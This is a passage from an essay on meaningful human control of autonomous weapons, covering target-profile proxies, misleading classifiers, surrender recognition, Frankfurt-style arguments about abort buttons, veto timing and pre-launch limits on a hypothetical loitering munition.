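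Asking people to think first may not be enough. Holbrook's participants had to commit to their own answer before the robot spoke, and most still deferred to it when it disagreed. They could check its claim only against a fading memory. People followed wrong advice much less often in the aircraft experiments, where they could often compare the advice with a picture. The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but the contrast suggests that operators need independent evidence as well as time to think.

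Holland Michel (2026), in *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, proposes replacing "meaningful" human control with "mindful" control, in which the user is attentive and makes a deliberate judgement. As part of this, the user would have to confirm through other sources that no civilians are near the target before approving an attack. People would probably argue about "mindful" as much as "meaningful", but the cross-check would give the user a specific fact that could change the decision.

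It also fits the research. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found that the most effective designs encourage users to think critically about the AI's advice and check it independently. Explanations of that advice can backfire if they are too simple or too demanding, especially with users who know little about AI. In Douer and Meyer's model, too, a human contributes most by adding something the machine lacks, such as a separate source of information.

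Cross-checking can also become a reflex. An operator who has confirmed the absence of civilians 200 times may tick the box the 201st time without looking. Consistently accurate systems may make this worse. According to a 2016 review that Kahn and colleagues cite, people make more automation-bias errors with such systems than with systems whose accuracy varies. A second source, like a second sensor on the munition, also adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the first.

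Militaries could test a design by planting known errors among the recommendations in exercises and recording which recommendations operators reject. If the design works, operators should reject more of the planted errors without rejecting more of the correct recommendations. Counting rejections alone would not be enough, because the random operator in the ResQu example rejects as many recommendations as the careful one.

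But a screen cannot give its operator more time to decide. Someone approving strikes in the valley might have several minutes to look for farmers near a tank, while a sailor whose ship is under missile attack has a few seconds, and a compulsory cross-check could use up all of them.

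## Moral reasons and the sensor features that stand in for them

When an operator has no time to check a target, or there is no operator at all, the attack depends on what the weapon's sensors can register, such as heat, shape, sound and movement. Whether an attack is legal and moral depends on other kinds of facts, such as whether someone is a combatant, whether a civilian is taking a direct part in the fighting, or whether a soldier has surrendered. No instrument measures these facts directly, so designers use proxy features, which are measurable features that correlate with them. For example, the sound of a heavy diesel engine can be a proxy for the presence of a tank.

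### From a reason to a sensor reading

Article 36's *Target profiles*, a discussion paper from August 2019, describes how these weapons work as a "sensor-analysis-force process". Sensors produce data, software checks the data against a target profile, and the weapon attacks if they match. With the human steps added, the sequence in the valley looks like this:

1. The commander has a reason to attack, because enemy tanks are in the valley and their crews are fighting.
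2. Engineers write a target profile. No sensor detects "enemy tank whose crew is still fighting", so they use features that such tanks usually have, namely a certain radar shape, engine sound and ground vibration.
3. Over the valley, the munition attacks whatever gives sensor readings that match all three.

The proxy replaces the moral fact at step 2, perhaps years before the war. After that, nothing in the munition represents enemies, crews or fighting. If a farmer's bulldozer has the shape, sound and vibration that engineers designed the munition to detect, the munition can attack it without malfunctioning.

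Article 36 distinguishes the target profile from the "intended target set", the things people want the weapon to hit. Designers intend an anti-personnel mine for people, but its profile may be anything that presses on it with a weight of more than 10 kg, including a goat. Most people and goats are too light to set off an anti-vehicle mine with a threshold of 150 kg, but a school bus can set it off as easily as an army lorry. A narrower profile reduces such mistakes but may cause the weapon to miss more of its intended targets.

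Not every weapon needs a profile. Article 36 contrasts weapons that apply force to a "what" with guns and bombs that apply it to a "where and when". A gun crew that fires at a map reference relies on someone's judgement that the target is there, and the shell needs no description of it. That judgement can be wrong, but it can draw on any kind of evidence, including a phone call from a farmer, whereas a profile can use only features that its designers thought of and the weapon's sensors can measure.

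### A classifier that looked for snow

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) give a well-known example of a misleading proxy in *Why Should I Trust You?*. They trained a program to tell wolves from huskies using 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the program labelled the animal a wolf whenever the bottom of the picture showed snow or a light background, whatever the animal looked like.

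Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use this example to explain what it means to track the right property. In their retelling, the program sorts new pictures without error, and then someone finds that it has been relying on the snow. Ribeiro and colleagues actually built a bad program on purpose, to see whether people would notice. Their experiment shows that a program can make this mistake, but not how often it happens when developers try to avoid it.

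Some invented counts show how a good score can hide the problem. Suppose the program sees 100 wolves and 100 huskies, and the background usually matches the animal:

| | In snow | Not in snow |
|---|---|---|
| Wolves | 95, all right | 5, all wrong |
| Huskies | 5, all wrong | 95, all right |

The program classifies 190 of the 200 animals correctly, or 95%, but gets every husky in snow wrong. A second program that used the animals' faces and made random mistakes 5% of the time would also score 95%. On 100 wolves and 100 huskies photographed in an Alaskan winter, with snow in every picture, the face program would still score about 95%, but the snow program would label every animal a wolf and score 50%.

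The munition could have the same problem with bulldozers. Suppose its testers try it on 100 tanks and 100 civilian vehicles, of which 90 are cars and lorries and 10 are bulldozers. It responds to heavy machines on tracks, so it flags all the tanks and bulldozers. It is right about 190 of the 200 vehicles, again 95%, and its false-alarm rate is 10%. Then the river in the valley floods, and farmers bring in 30 bulldozers to rebuild the banks. If the valley has only 10 other civilian vehicles, the false-alarm rate rises to 75%, though the munition has not changed. This is worse than the base-rate problem, in which a recogniser's error rates stay fixed and only the proportion of tanks changes.

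Better recognition would solve only part of the problem. Even if the munition never confused a tank with a bulldozer, being a tank would still be only a proxy for being a legitimate target. The tank might belong to an ally or stand in a village square as a war memorial, or its crew might be surrendering.

### Two military examples that do not hold up

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also mention a machine-learning system that allegedly confused enemy and friendly tanks because, in its training pictures, many of the enemy tanks stood under clouds and many of the friendly ones under clear skies. This story is probably a legend. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, collects many versions of it and finds no original source. The versions disagree on whether the network was meant to separate American from Russian tanks or forests with tanks from forests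 without them, and on whether it actually learned the weather, the angle of the shadows or differences in film development. The essay suggests that the story grew out of a speculative question at a conference in the 1960s. *Detecting Tanks*, a blog post, quotes a 1992 version that already uses the word "legend".

Their other example is Goalkeeper, an automatic gun that defends ships against missiles. They write that the British navy used it in the Falklands War of 1982, and that it mistook an Argentine Exocet missile for a friendly one because the Exocet was French. It can't have happened this way, because Britain first ordered the guns in May 1984, according to Hansard, the record of the British Parliament. A minister said that Goalkeeper would "enter service shortly" (Hansard 1987).

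The story resembles a claim that the computers on HMS Sheffield, a destroyer hit by an Exocet during the war, identified the missile as friendly. In Hansard (1983), a minister denies this and calls the allegations "without foundation". The government had an interest in defending its equipment, so the denial doesn't settle what happened on the Sheffield. But the order date rules out the Goalkeeper version.

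Without these two stories, there is less reason to think such failures are common in weapons. In the essay, Gwern accepts that networks can learn irrelevant features but argues that the tank story exaggerates the danger.

### Whether a perfect record would be enough

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's argument doesn't require a weapon to have made any mistakes, because it concerns what the weapon would do in other possible situations. Applied to the munition, it runs as follows:

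1. A weapon tracks a reason only if its behaviour would change with that reason across a wide range of possible situations.
2. The munition's behaviour changes only when its proxy features change.
3. In some of those situations, the reason changes but the proxy features do not, as when a tank crew surrenders with the engine running.
4. Therefore, the munition does not track the reason.

A perfect record would not change this, since it could mean that no crew had surrendered and no bulldozer had appeared. Even if the munition did not attack a crew that surrendered, it might not be responding to the surrender. If the crew switched off the engine before climbing out, the munition would fly on because the sound no longer matched, but it would also fly past a crew waiting in ambush with the engine off.

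As with causal control, whether a proxy is good enough depends on which situations count. If every conceivable situation counts, nobody tracks anything, since a good enough replica of a tank would fool any soldier. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want a system to work in "a great variety of possible worlds", but they also accept that people may need to set a reasonable threshold for its reliability. On that standard, a proxy could be good enough if the correlation held in every situation that might realistically arise where and when people used the weapon, so the argument counts only against fragile proxies.

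Knowing why a sensor feature correlates with a type of target helps in judging how well it identifies that target. An anti-ship missile flies fast and low because this makes it harder to shoot down, so its speed and height are closely connected to what makes it dangerous. Tanks have tracks because they are heavy and must cross soft ground, but bulldozers have tracks for the same reason. A gun barrel would be a better sign of a tank, because bulldozers don't need one.

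But an enemy can break even a good correlation on purpose, for example by fixing a length of pipe to a tractor to draw fire. The range of situations should therefore include any that an enemy could create, even those that would almost never arise by accident.

### Uniforms, white flags and raised hands

Soldiers use proxies too, and the law often specifies which ones. In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2023) argues that critics exaggerate how often soldiers need to understand an enemy's mind. In a war between states, the law allows attacks on uniformed soldiers even when they are asleep, so an attacker only needs to recognise the uniform.

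The law treats surrender similarly. It protects someone who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender", and an official commentary on the treaty describes how people do this. Soldiers lay down their weapons and raise their hands, or stop firing, wave a white flag and come out of shelter. An aircrew waggles the plane's wings while opening the cockpit, if possible. A ship stops firing and lowers its flag. A soldier who makes the recognised gestures is protected even if the other side suspects a trick, while one who wants to surrender but shows no sign of it remains a lawful target.

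This is a strong reply. If the law protects anyone who clearly makes the gesture, then raised hands are part of what surrender is in law, not just a proxy for it. But a weapon still needs a proxy for the gesture, such as a pattern in a camera image.

Heller thinks machines can do this task well, and cites an earlier paper in which Wood says autonomous weapons can already recognise raised hands. Heller also mentions a commercial system that sorted photographs of consumer goods into a thousand categories with 94.78% accuracy, and a security product that recognises some types of weapon with nearly 95% certainty. Newer systems may well do better. But the snow program in the example above also scored 95%. An average doesn't show where the errors fall, so a recogniser with an excellent average might still miss every soldier who surrendered while lying down.

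Sparrow objected that signs of surrender vary between countries and types of military unit, so recognising surrender means recognising an intention. Heller replies that only a limited number of behaviours count as surrender. However, the commentary introduces its description with "in general", which suggests a set of typical examples more than a complete list. The passage Heller quotes also gives no specific signal for a tank crew.

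Civilians who take a direct part in fighting are a harder case, because they lose their protection only while they do so. Heller points out that many of these acts are visible, such as shooting at the enemy or delivering ammunition to the front line. But Human Rights Watch imagines two children playing with toy guns near a soldier while their frightened mother runs after them, shouting. Heller concedes that a human would understand this scene better than a machine if the guns looked real and the mother's words didn't make the game obvious, but adds that a new recruit who has not slept for 36 hours and has just seen a friend die is very likely to make a serious mistake anyway.

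If soldiers may rely on uniforms and gestures, it would be unreasonable to forbid weapons from using proxies altogether. But the signs recognized in law have an advantage over engine noise, because people wear uniforms and raise their hands to show others their status, and both sides know what these signs mean. A farmer has never agreed that driving a loud tracked machine marks him as a target.

### Objects and people

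Users can also choose places where the proxy matches the fact. In a desert with no civilian traffic, every heavy tracked vehicle may be a tank, so even a crude munition would not hit any bulldozers. Keeping cyclists off a self-driving car's road is the same kind of solution.

But choosing where to use a weapon does much less to solve the problem of surrender. A tank crew can surrender in an empty desert, and a warship's crew on the high seas. Surrender is impossible only when the target has nobody on board, as with a missile. Treating anti-tank weapons simply as weapons against objects is therefore misleading, because tanks have people inside them.

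The table gives some invented examples of how sensor features and the relevant facts can come apart.

| Relevant fact | What a sensor might register | How they could come apart |
|---|---|---|
| An enemy missile is approaching | Speed and height | A friendly jet flies fast and low |
| A vehicle is an enemy tank | Shape, engine sound, vibration | It is a bulldozer or an ally's tank |
| A person is a combatant | Uniform | A civilian is wearing an old army jacket |
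| A civilian is taking a direct part in the fighting | A gun in the hands | A child has a toy gun |
| A soldier has surrendered | Raised hands, white cloth | A crew surrenders by radio |

A tank normally stays a tank, but a person's status can change in a second with little outward sign. For instance, the law protects soldiers whose wounds have put them out of action, but on a thermal camera a wounded soldier lying still may look much like a sniper.

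Article 36 wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people. Its *Targeting people* (2019) describes how such weapons might detect people using contours, features, gestures or similar "proxy indicators". In its podcast episode *Target profiles and labels*, the host adds that a machine "does not genuinely recognize a human person as a person". That may be true, but it doesn't show that the machine would attack the wrong people. The stronger argument about control is that the signs of a person's status are less stable than the signs of a tank or missile, so a profile of a person is more likely to be out of date when the weapon strikes.

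This matters more as AI lets weapons engage more kinds of target. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Sari (2026) expects machine learning to extend automated weapons beyond missiles and military aircraft to a wider set of targets and environments.

Sari also examines the legal duty to verify a target before attacking it, and divides that duty into gathering information, assessing its reliability, classifying the target in law and establishing which particular person or object it is. Before launch, the commander can check that vehicles matching the profile are usually tanks and that enemy tanks are lawful targets, but not that the vehicle the munition finds forty minutes later is a tank. Sari concludes that nobody can fully discharge the duty when activating such a weapon, because it applies to the actual object or person under attack. On this view, verification depends partly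 on the match between sensor readings and profile, so a bad proxy undermines a legal safeguard as well as the weapon's accuracy.

AI targeting systems can also use proxies that don't come from a weapon's sensors, such as personal data used to mark someone as a militant. In *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, Article 36 calls for rules to stop AI-driven systems from serving as the primary basis for life-and-death decisions. It also wants states to recognise people's right to keep their personal data out of these systems.

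### Noticing that a proxy has failed

Suppose an officer tells a soldier to fire a rocket at anything on tracks that comes over the ridge. A bulldozer appears, with a farmer waving from the cab. The order covers the bulldozer, but the soldier will probably hold fire because they know the order was meant to stop tanks. A munition set to follow the same rule has no information about its purpose. People also rely on proxies such as tracks, so their most plausible advantage is that they can notice when a proxy has failed.

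They don't always notice, though. Ribeiro and colleagues showed 27 graduate students ten of the husky program's answers. Eight were right, and the mistakes were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. All the students had taken a course in machine learning, but ten trusted the program, and only 12 mentioned the snow or background as something it might be using. After the researchers showed them which parts of each picture had influenced the program's answer, 25 mentioned the background and only three trusted the program. The experiment was small and did not involve weapons, but it suggests that people may need to see what a machine responds to before they can tell that it is responding to the wrong thing.

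Machines might also learn to detect that the bulldozer is the wrong target. Engineers could add a check for a bulldozer's blade, but this would only be another proxy. A more capable system could receive the purpose of the attack as an instruction and judge whether the whole scene fitted it. The argument about tracking doesn't rule this out. However, such a system would partly determine its own targets, and Article 36 wants to prohibit weapons that can change the conditions under which they apply force. The system would also be harder to predict than a munition with a fixed profile, although the fixed profile is what causes the munition to strike the bulldozer.

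A compromise would let the weapon depart from its profile only to hold fire. It could spare something that matched the profile but looked like the wrong target, and it could never attack something that didn't match. The commander would know less about which tanks the munition would destroy, but would still know the limits of what it might attack. An enemy could exploit this by disguising tanks as farm machinery, so a commander who urgently needed to stop the tanks might refuse to use such a weapon. The compromise also wouldn't save a crew whose surrender the munition couldn't detect.

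## Guiding an attack and being able to stop it

A tank crew that surrenders in a way the munition can't detect might still survive if someone is watching and can call off the attack. This suggests that a person controls an attack if they could have stopped it. On another view, a person controls an attack if their reasons shape it, whether or not they could have stopped it. People usually have both kinds of control. A rifleman, for example, chooses a target for reasons and can lower the rifle at any moment. But philosophers have a thought experiment in which a person has only one of them.

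### Frankfurt's unused device

People who want to avoid blame often say "I had no choice" or "I couldn't help it". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) links such excuses to the principle that a person is morally responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise. Frankfurt's *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969) argues that this principle is false.

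In Frankfurt's thought experiment, Black wants Jones to do a certain thing but would rather not interfere. Black can tell what Jones is about to decide. If Jones were about to decide against it, Black would use a threat, a potion or direct manipulation of Jones's brain to make him do it. But Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, so Black does nothing. Frankfurt notes that a machine could take Black's place. Fischer (1982), in *Responsibility and Control*, describes such a version, in which Black is a neurosurgeon who has put a device in Jones's brain. If Jones showed signs of deciding to vote for Carter, the device would make him vote for Reagan, but he votes for Reagan on his own.

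Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems just as responsible as he would be without Black. Frankfurt argues that circumstances can make an act unavoidable without causing it. Jones would have done the same thing for the same reasons if Black had not been there. A threat normally excuses someone because it causes the act as well as ruling out the alternatives. Frankfurt therefore proposes a narrower principle, which excuses people only if they acted solely because they could not have done otherwise.

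Fischer and Ravizza use such cases to distinguish two kinds of control. Regulative control is the power to bring about a different outcome, and Jones lacks it. But he does have guidance control, because his act comes from his own reasons-responsive deliberation. In Fischer's view, guidance control is the only kind of control that moral responsibility requires.

One common reply is that Jones does have an alternative, though a tiny one. *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* explains that the device needs some early sign of what Jones will decide, such as a moment of hesitation, and that whether he gives this sign is up to him. Fischer answers a related argument by distinguishing an ability to do something else from a mere possibility that something else will happen. If the device took over, Jones would not be acting on his own reasoning. Whatever this dispute means for free will,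 a tiny alternative is little help to people under attack if a machine forces the strike after the operator hesitates.

### From the choice to the explosion

Control over weapons also concerns what happens after someone acts. Fischer and Ravizza (1992), in *The Inevitable*, compare two cases. In the first, Sam shoots a mayor for his own reasons, while Jack stands by with a brain device that would have made Sam shoot anyway. In the second, Elizabeth has launched a missile at Washington. Joan deflects it towards a less populated part of the city, but she could not have deflected it away from the city.

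Neither Sam nor Joan could have prevented the outcome. But Fischer and Ravizza hold Sam responsible for the mayor's death, and they don't hold Joan responsible for the fact that a missile hit Washington. She is responsible only for which part it hit. Their test has two stages:

1. The person's action comes from a mechanism that responds to reasons.
2. The outcome is sensitive to the action, so that if the person had acted differently, and no idle backup had come into play, it would not have happened.

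If Sam had not pulled the trigger and Jack's device had stayed idle, the mayor would have lived. If Joan had done nothing, the missile would still have hit Washington, because it was already on its way.

An operator who can redirect a munition in flight but can't call it off is in Joan's position. They guide where the explosion happens but not whether there is one. Fischer and Ravizza's test also differs from Himmelreich's, under which an operator doesn't control the launch if a colleague stands ready to do it instead. A colleague who never touched the controls makes no difference under Fischer and Ravizza's test.

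### Four operators

Suppose the munition in the valley has a camera, a radio link and an abort button for its operator. In each of the following cases, it finds and destroys an enemy tank whose crew is still fighting, and harms nobody else.

- Ana's commander has planned the attack carefully. Ana watches the video, sees that the crew is fighting and that no farmers are near, and rightly lets the attack proceed. Her abort button works.
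- Ben's abort button works too, but he spends the whole hour looking at his phone. His commander launched the munition with its factory settings and gave the valley little thought.
- Cleo's commander spent the night checking that the farmers had left, and chose the search area and the hour accordingly. Cleo watches as carefully as Ana and agrees with the attack. Nobody has noticed that her abort link has failed.
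- Dan is looking at his phone, his commander used the factory settings, and his abort link has failed.

| Operator | Do human reasons shape this attack? | Could the operator stop it? | What if the crew surrendered after launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | She would abort |
| Ben | Hardly | Yes | The munition would strike |
| Cleo | Yes | No | She would press the button, but the munition would strike |
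| Dan | Hardly | No | The munition would strike |

There is control in Ana's case whether control means guiding the attack or being able to stop it. There is control in Cleo's case only in the first sense, and in Ben's only in the second.

Ben is a problem for the second view. By Himmelreich's test, he has causal control over whether the attack continues, but a surrender would make no difference to what he does. He seems to have control and to be failing to exercise it, like a driver with good brakes who isn't watching the road, which explains why he deserves more blame than someone who never had a button. But this also means Ben would satisfy a rule that required only a working veto.

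Cleo is a problem for the first view. Without a working link to carry her decision to the munition, the attack can't respond to her at all. Her broken link therefore differs from Black's device, which is an addition that leaves Jones's own deliberation intact, even though everything would have happened in the same way if the link had worked.

Whether Cleo has control under Fischer and Ravizza's theory depends on what counts as the "mechanism", and they admit that they have no explicit criterion for this. If the mechanism is Cleo's own thinking, it responds well to reasons. If it is the whole arrangement of people and equipment, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose, it does not, because it would have killed a crew that surrendered. Fischer and Ravizza point out that possible situations matter to guidance control only because they reveal what the actual mechanism is disposed to do, and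 nobody needs the power to bring them about. So the broken link counts against control in Cleo's case even on the guidance view. The attack reflects the reasons her commander had at launch, but it can't respond to Cleo if new reasons arise.

### Launching an attack and letting it continue

The four operators also differ from Jones in that they let an attack continue rather than launch one, and philosophers often judge omissions differently from acts. Whittle (2017), in *Responsibility in Context*, discusses John, who sees a child drowning and can't be bothered to help. He doesn't know that sharks would have eaten him if he had tried. Most philosophers conclude that John is responsible for his indifference but not for the child's death. By contrast, someone who destroys a city with a missile seems responsible for the destruction even if another person would otherwise have destroyed it the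 same way.

Whittle explains the difference through causation. People are responsible only for their own acts and omissions and for what these cause. The launch caused the destruction of the city, but John did not cause the drowning by staying on the beach, because the child would have died anyway.

If the crew in Dan's case had surrendered, Dan would have been in John's position. We could blame him for not looking, but pressing the button would have saved nobody. His commander would have been more like the person who launched the missile. Frankfurt's argument therefore seems to fit commanders who order attacks better than operators who supervise them.

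Responsibility doesn't always require the power to prevent an outcome, even when someone is responsible for failing to act. In a case that Whittle adapts from Carolina Sartorio, two people must press their buttons at the same moment to stop a chemical explosion, and neither bothers. Each seems responsible, although neither could have stopped it alone. If aborting an attack required two officers to agree, neither could escape blame just by pointing to the other's inaction.

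But if the second button is automatic and has jammed, the person who doesn't press the first one no longer seems responsible for the explosion. Whittle doubts that this is simply because a machine failed instead of a person. If there were only one shark, and it was old, lazy and full, John would be responsible for not attempting the rescue. Similarly, an operator whose abort link sometimes drops out should still press the abort button.

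### Blaming people and preventing harm

A more basic objection to using Frankfurt's argument for weapons is that Frankfurt asks when a person is responsible for what they did, whereas much of the demand for human control is about preventing wrongful deaths. An unused device might matter a great deal for preventing such deaths even if it doesn't affect responsibility.

Suppose a military carries out 1,000 attacks like Cleo's, all with broken abort links, and the crew surrenders after launch in 20 of them. In those 20, attentive operators press the abort button and the crews die anyway. In each of the other 980, everything happens just as it would have with a working link, as someone following Frankfurt could point out. But Frankfurt's story is about one occasion, on which Black never has to interfere, while a rule about weapons has to cover all 1,000 attacks, including the 20 in which the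 fault matters.

Fischer's account of why responsibility matters supports this objection. Fischer compares acting freely to artistic self-expression, like writing a sentence in the story of one's life, which doesn't require alternatives. This contrasts with the view that acting freely is valuable because we make a difference to the world, which Fischer rejects. Fischer's account may explain well why people value being responsible. But an abort button is meant to make a difference, such as by sparing a crew that is surrendering, and the operator's self-expression doesn't do that.

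Frankfurt's argument is controversial even as an argument about blame. In *Defending the principle of alternate possibilities*, Copp (1997) defends the principle for blameworthiness, partly by appealing to the maxim that "ought implies can". By this maxim, if Cleo cannot stop the attack, it isn't true that she ought to stop it, though she might still have a duty to try, or have had a duty to check the link beforehand.

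Still, a veto isn't the only way to prevent harm, and it can cause harm too. A commander who waits until the farmers have left may protect them better than a supervisor like Ben. A sailor who wrongly stops a ship's gun from firing at a missile may get the crew killed. Frankfurt's argument also supports the more limited conclusion that a commander who orders an unlawful attack, and would have let it run to the end anyway, can't use a broken abort link as an excuse.

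### What an effective veto needs

For an operator to have an effective veto, five things must be in place:

- a signal that shows what the weapon is about to attack, early enough to be useful;
- time to notice the signal, judge the attack and stop it;
- enough understanding to recognise a mistaken or unlawful attack;
- authority to abort without first asking permission;
- a link that carries the command to a weapon that will obey it.

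If any of these is missing, an abort button may not protect the people under attack. Suppose the munition alerts its operator when it picks a target and strikes 8 seconds later. The operator takes 4 seconds to notice the alert and 5 to judge the attack, so they decide to abort one second after the explosion. The operator is still "on the loop" in the sense of watching the attack and having a working abort button.

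Real operators' decision times would vary. If the times followed a bell curve with a mean of 9 seconds and a standard deviation of 2, operators would decide within 8 seconds about 31% of the time. If pressing the button and sending the command took another second, they would be in time only 16% of the time. They would then need 14 seconds between the alert and the strike to be in time about 98% of the time. If two alerts arrived together, an operator who took 9 seconds over each would need 18 seconds to decide on both.

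One solution is to let the operator pause the attack before judging it. Noticing the alert and sending a command would take about 5 seconds, and the munition could circle until the operator decided. This might work against a parked tank, but there is no time to pause a ship's gun while a missile approaches.

Another solution is to require the operator's approval instead of offering a veto, so that an attack does not go ahead just because the operator is slow to decide.

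Sharkey demands a quick way to abort an attack, and the timing example shows that how quick it must be depends on the last moment when an abort would still work. Someone could intervene very soon after the alert and still be too late.

Operators may also be able to end the whole mission, which helps when the situation changes more slowly. If the harvest starts 20 minutes into the hour, an operator watching the valley may have several minutes to recall the munition before it finds a harvester. But ending the mission to spare one crew means giving up the attack on every other tank. Recalling the munition in time also requires someone to stay alert for an hour in which nothing may happen, and automation bias may make them trust the munition when something does.

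Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an example of clear authority from civil aviation, where collision avoidance systems steer aircraft away from each other. Pilots normally defer to the system in split-second emergencies, but policies say when they may override it, for example when the other aircraft's pilot is obviously overriding their own system. Van den Hoven also argues that pilots must make sure beforehand, by checking themselves or having others check, that the system will let them do what they ought to do. By the same reasoning, Cleo should have made sure that someone tested the abort link before launch, though it could still have failed afterwards.

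Engineers can plan for such a failure by making the weapon break off its attack when it loses the link. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) describes a related rule in the original 2012 version of the Pentagon's directive, which required a weapon to seek further input or end an engagement if it could not complete it as its operator intended. Firlej and Taeihagh call an operator's ability to override the machine "direct control" and the level of trust people can have in the machine's performance "indirect control". Breaking off whenever the link fails would protect a surrendering crew, but an enemy could then stop every attack by jamming the signal. A commander who turned the feature off for that reason would be relying on indirect control.

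### Facts that defeat the system's conclusion

An operator with enough time and a working link still needs a reason to think the weapon is wrong. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Spotting When Algorithms Are Wrong*, describe users as "epistemically dependent" on a system when they can't easily check its output. They propose designing systems to provide "defeaters", information that counts against a conclusion. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the conclusion is false, while an undercutting defeater weakens the support for it, for instance by showing that a sensor is unreliable in current conditions.

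The first of two military examples is from 1983, when a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Stanislav Petrov had about 25 minutes before a missile might strike, and after five minutes he decided it was probably a false alarm. He thought a real first strike would involve more than five missiles, which was a reason to believe the report was false (a rebutting defeater). He also distrusted the system, which was a reason not to rely on its report (an undercutting defeater). The system had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds.

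In 1988, the crew of the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The ship's system first identified the plane correctly as civilian. It then reported a military aircraft, because an operator had forgotten to reset its range and it picked up a different plane on the ground. The crew had evidence against this report (defeaters) but didn't pick it up in time. One operator missed the flight in the ship's log of commercial flights, partly because of confusion over time zones. Some screens showed that the plane was climbing, whereas an attacking plane would have been descending, but these screens were too far from the one showing the plane's path.

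In 2025, Veluwenkamp and Buijsman proposed "operator contestability", which lets operators give a system facts that overturn its conclusion. For example, an operator who saw a farmer climb into a vehicle could mark it as a harvester, and the munition could leave it alone and keep searching for tanks. The operator would stop one strike and guide the rest of the attack, whereas a plain veto would only let them stop the attack.

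Suppose, with invented numbers, that in a place with as many tanks as civilian vehicles, such as the army depot, a vehicle that the recogniser flags is 98% likely to be a tank. If the operator enters that the civilian vehicles there are all harvesters, and the recogniser flags half of all harvesters, the probability falls to 66%. The operator's information is an undercutting defeater. A report that a farmer is driving would be a rebutting defeater, and if such a report were 100 times as likely for a civilian vehicle as for a tank, it would reduce the original 98% to 32%. A munition set to strike only when the probability is above 90% would not strike in either case.

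Contesting a munition's conclusion may take longer than pressing a button, so it would be little use in an 8-second attack unless the operator could pause the attack first. The munition must also be able to use the information the operator provides. It has no concept of surrender, but engineers could let the operator mark a vehicle as off limits without giving a reason. Operators can make mistakes, and an enemy who broke into the radio link could mark tanks as harvesters. If the munition used this information only to hold fire, false information would let tanks escape but would not make it attack a farmer. Without a radio link, people would have to enter any such information before launch.

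## Control exercised before launch through plans and limits

Once a munition without a radio link is in the air, nobody can steer it, correct it or call it off, so any control people have over its attacks must come from what they did beforehand. Wood argues that a weapon can remain under meaningful human control after launch if its users competently choose its equipment, place, time and settings. Wood assumes that these users act in good faith and try to obey the law.

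### Narrowing what the munition can do

Wood starts with what a weapon might do after launch, which people can limit in several ways. Some limits are physical. A drone that carries a single grenade can't bring down a tall building, and one with a range of five miles can't attack a city fifty miles away.

Other limits concern place and time. Wood describes an anti-tank weapon that can't tell tanks from heavy farm machinery, and suggests keeping it out of farmland or launching it at night, when enemy tanks may be out but farmers probably aren't.

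Users can also adjust what the weapon treats as a target. They can require matching readings from several sensors, raise the confidence level it needs before attacking, or load a list of markings that identify objects it must never strike. They can also switch off the vibration sensor on soft ground, where tanks cause little vibration.

The table applies such limits to the valley, with invented details.

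| Limit set before launch | What it rules out | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware: four small warheads | A fifth strike | Strikes on four vehicles of any kind, anywhere in range |
| Place: the valley's boundaries | Strikes on the village over the ridge | Strikes on farm machines in the valley |
| Time: one hour from 2 a.m. | Strikes on daytime farm traffic | A strike on a farmer who is harvesting at night |
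| Targeting: shape, sound and vibration match, and a thermal camera detects a gun barrel | Strikes on cars and most farm machines | A strike on a tank whose crew has surrendered |

The choice of hour alone could greatly change the share of flagged vehicles that are tanks. In the earlier example, the valley held 10 tanks and 990 civilian vehicles, and only 32% of the vehicles that the recogniser flagged were tanks. Suppose that at 2 a.m. only 50 civilian vehicles had their engines running and the rest were too quiet to match the profile. With its 2% false-alarm rate, the recogniser would flag one of those 50 on average. About 90% of the flagged vehicles would then be tanks, with the same recogniser.

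But the commander has to know which limits to set. A commander who doesn't know that the munition confuses harvesters with tanks has no reason to wait for night, and one who does may not realise that farmers sometimes harvest through the night when rain is coming. Wood accepts that control depends on such competence. The view therefore requires considerable epistemic control as well as the power to choose the settings.

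### The policy loop and the firing loop

Wood borrows the distinction between a "policy loop" and a "firing loop" from Sean Welsh's 2016 article in The Conversation, *We need to keep humans in the loop when robots fight wars*. In the policy loop, someone or something makes the rules for what counts as a target, and in the firing loop, the weapon or its crew applies them. The usual talk of humans in, on or off the loop covers only the firing loop.

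| System | Who makes the targeting rules | Human place in the firing loop |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot, an anti-missile system | People | In: it fires only after someone presses a button |
| Phalanx | People | On: it fires unless someone aborts |
| Anti-tank mine | People | Off |
| Skynet, the computer in the *Terminator* films | The machine | Off |

Welsh wants humans in both loops wherever the pace of battle permits, and would ban weapons that make their own targeting rules. Wood thinks only the policy loop matters for meaningful control. They would probably disagree about the valley, where a person may have several minutes to look at a parked tank before the attack.

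The policy loop can include many people. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* divides control among developers, who choose the training data and design the screens; commanders, who limit the area, time and kinds of target; and operators, who guide and watch the weapon and end attacks. It suggests that a commander's limits can matter more than a last-minute intervention, and that operators may have the least control of the three. Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway?* adds the campaign planner who allows autonomous strikes only in remote areas.

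This picture is more realistic than one in which everything depends on the person who fires the weapon. But when several people share control, a problem is easier to miss because each may know only part of it. For example, only the engineer may know that harvesters match the target profile, and only the commander that the harvest has started. Just Security therefore recommends that states specify who makes each judgement, and when.

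### Extending the will or handing it over

Wood calls a system "will-extending" if its user understands it well enough to foresee roughly what it will do and to set suitable limits. Suppose a soldier wants to destroy every armoured vehicle in one square of the map and sends a weapon that can do it. In Wood's view, each strike on an armoured vehicle there follows from what the soldier wanted, even though the soldier never chose a particular vehicle.

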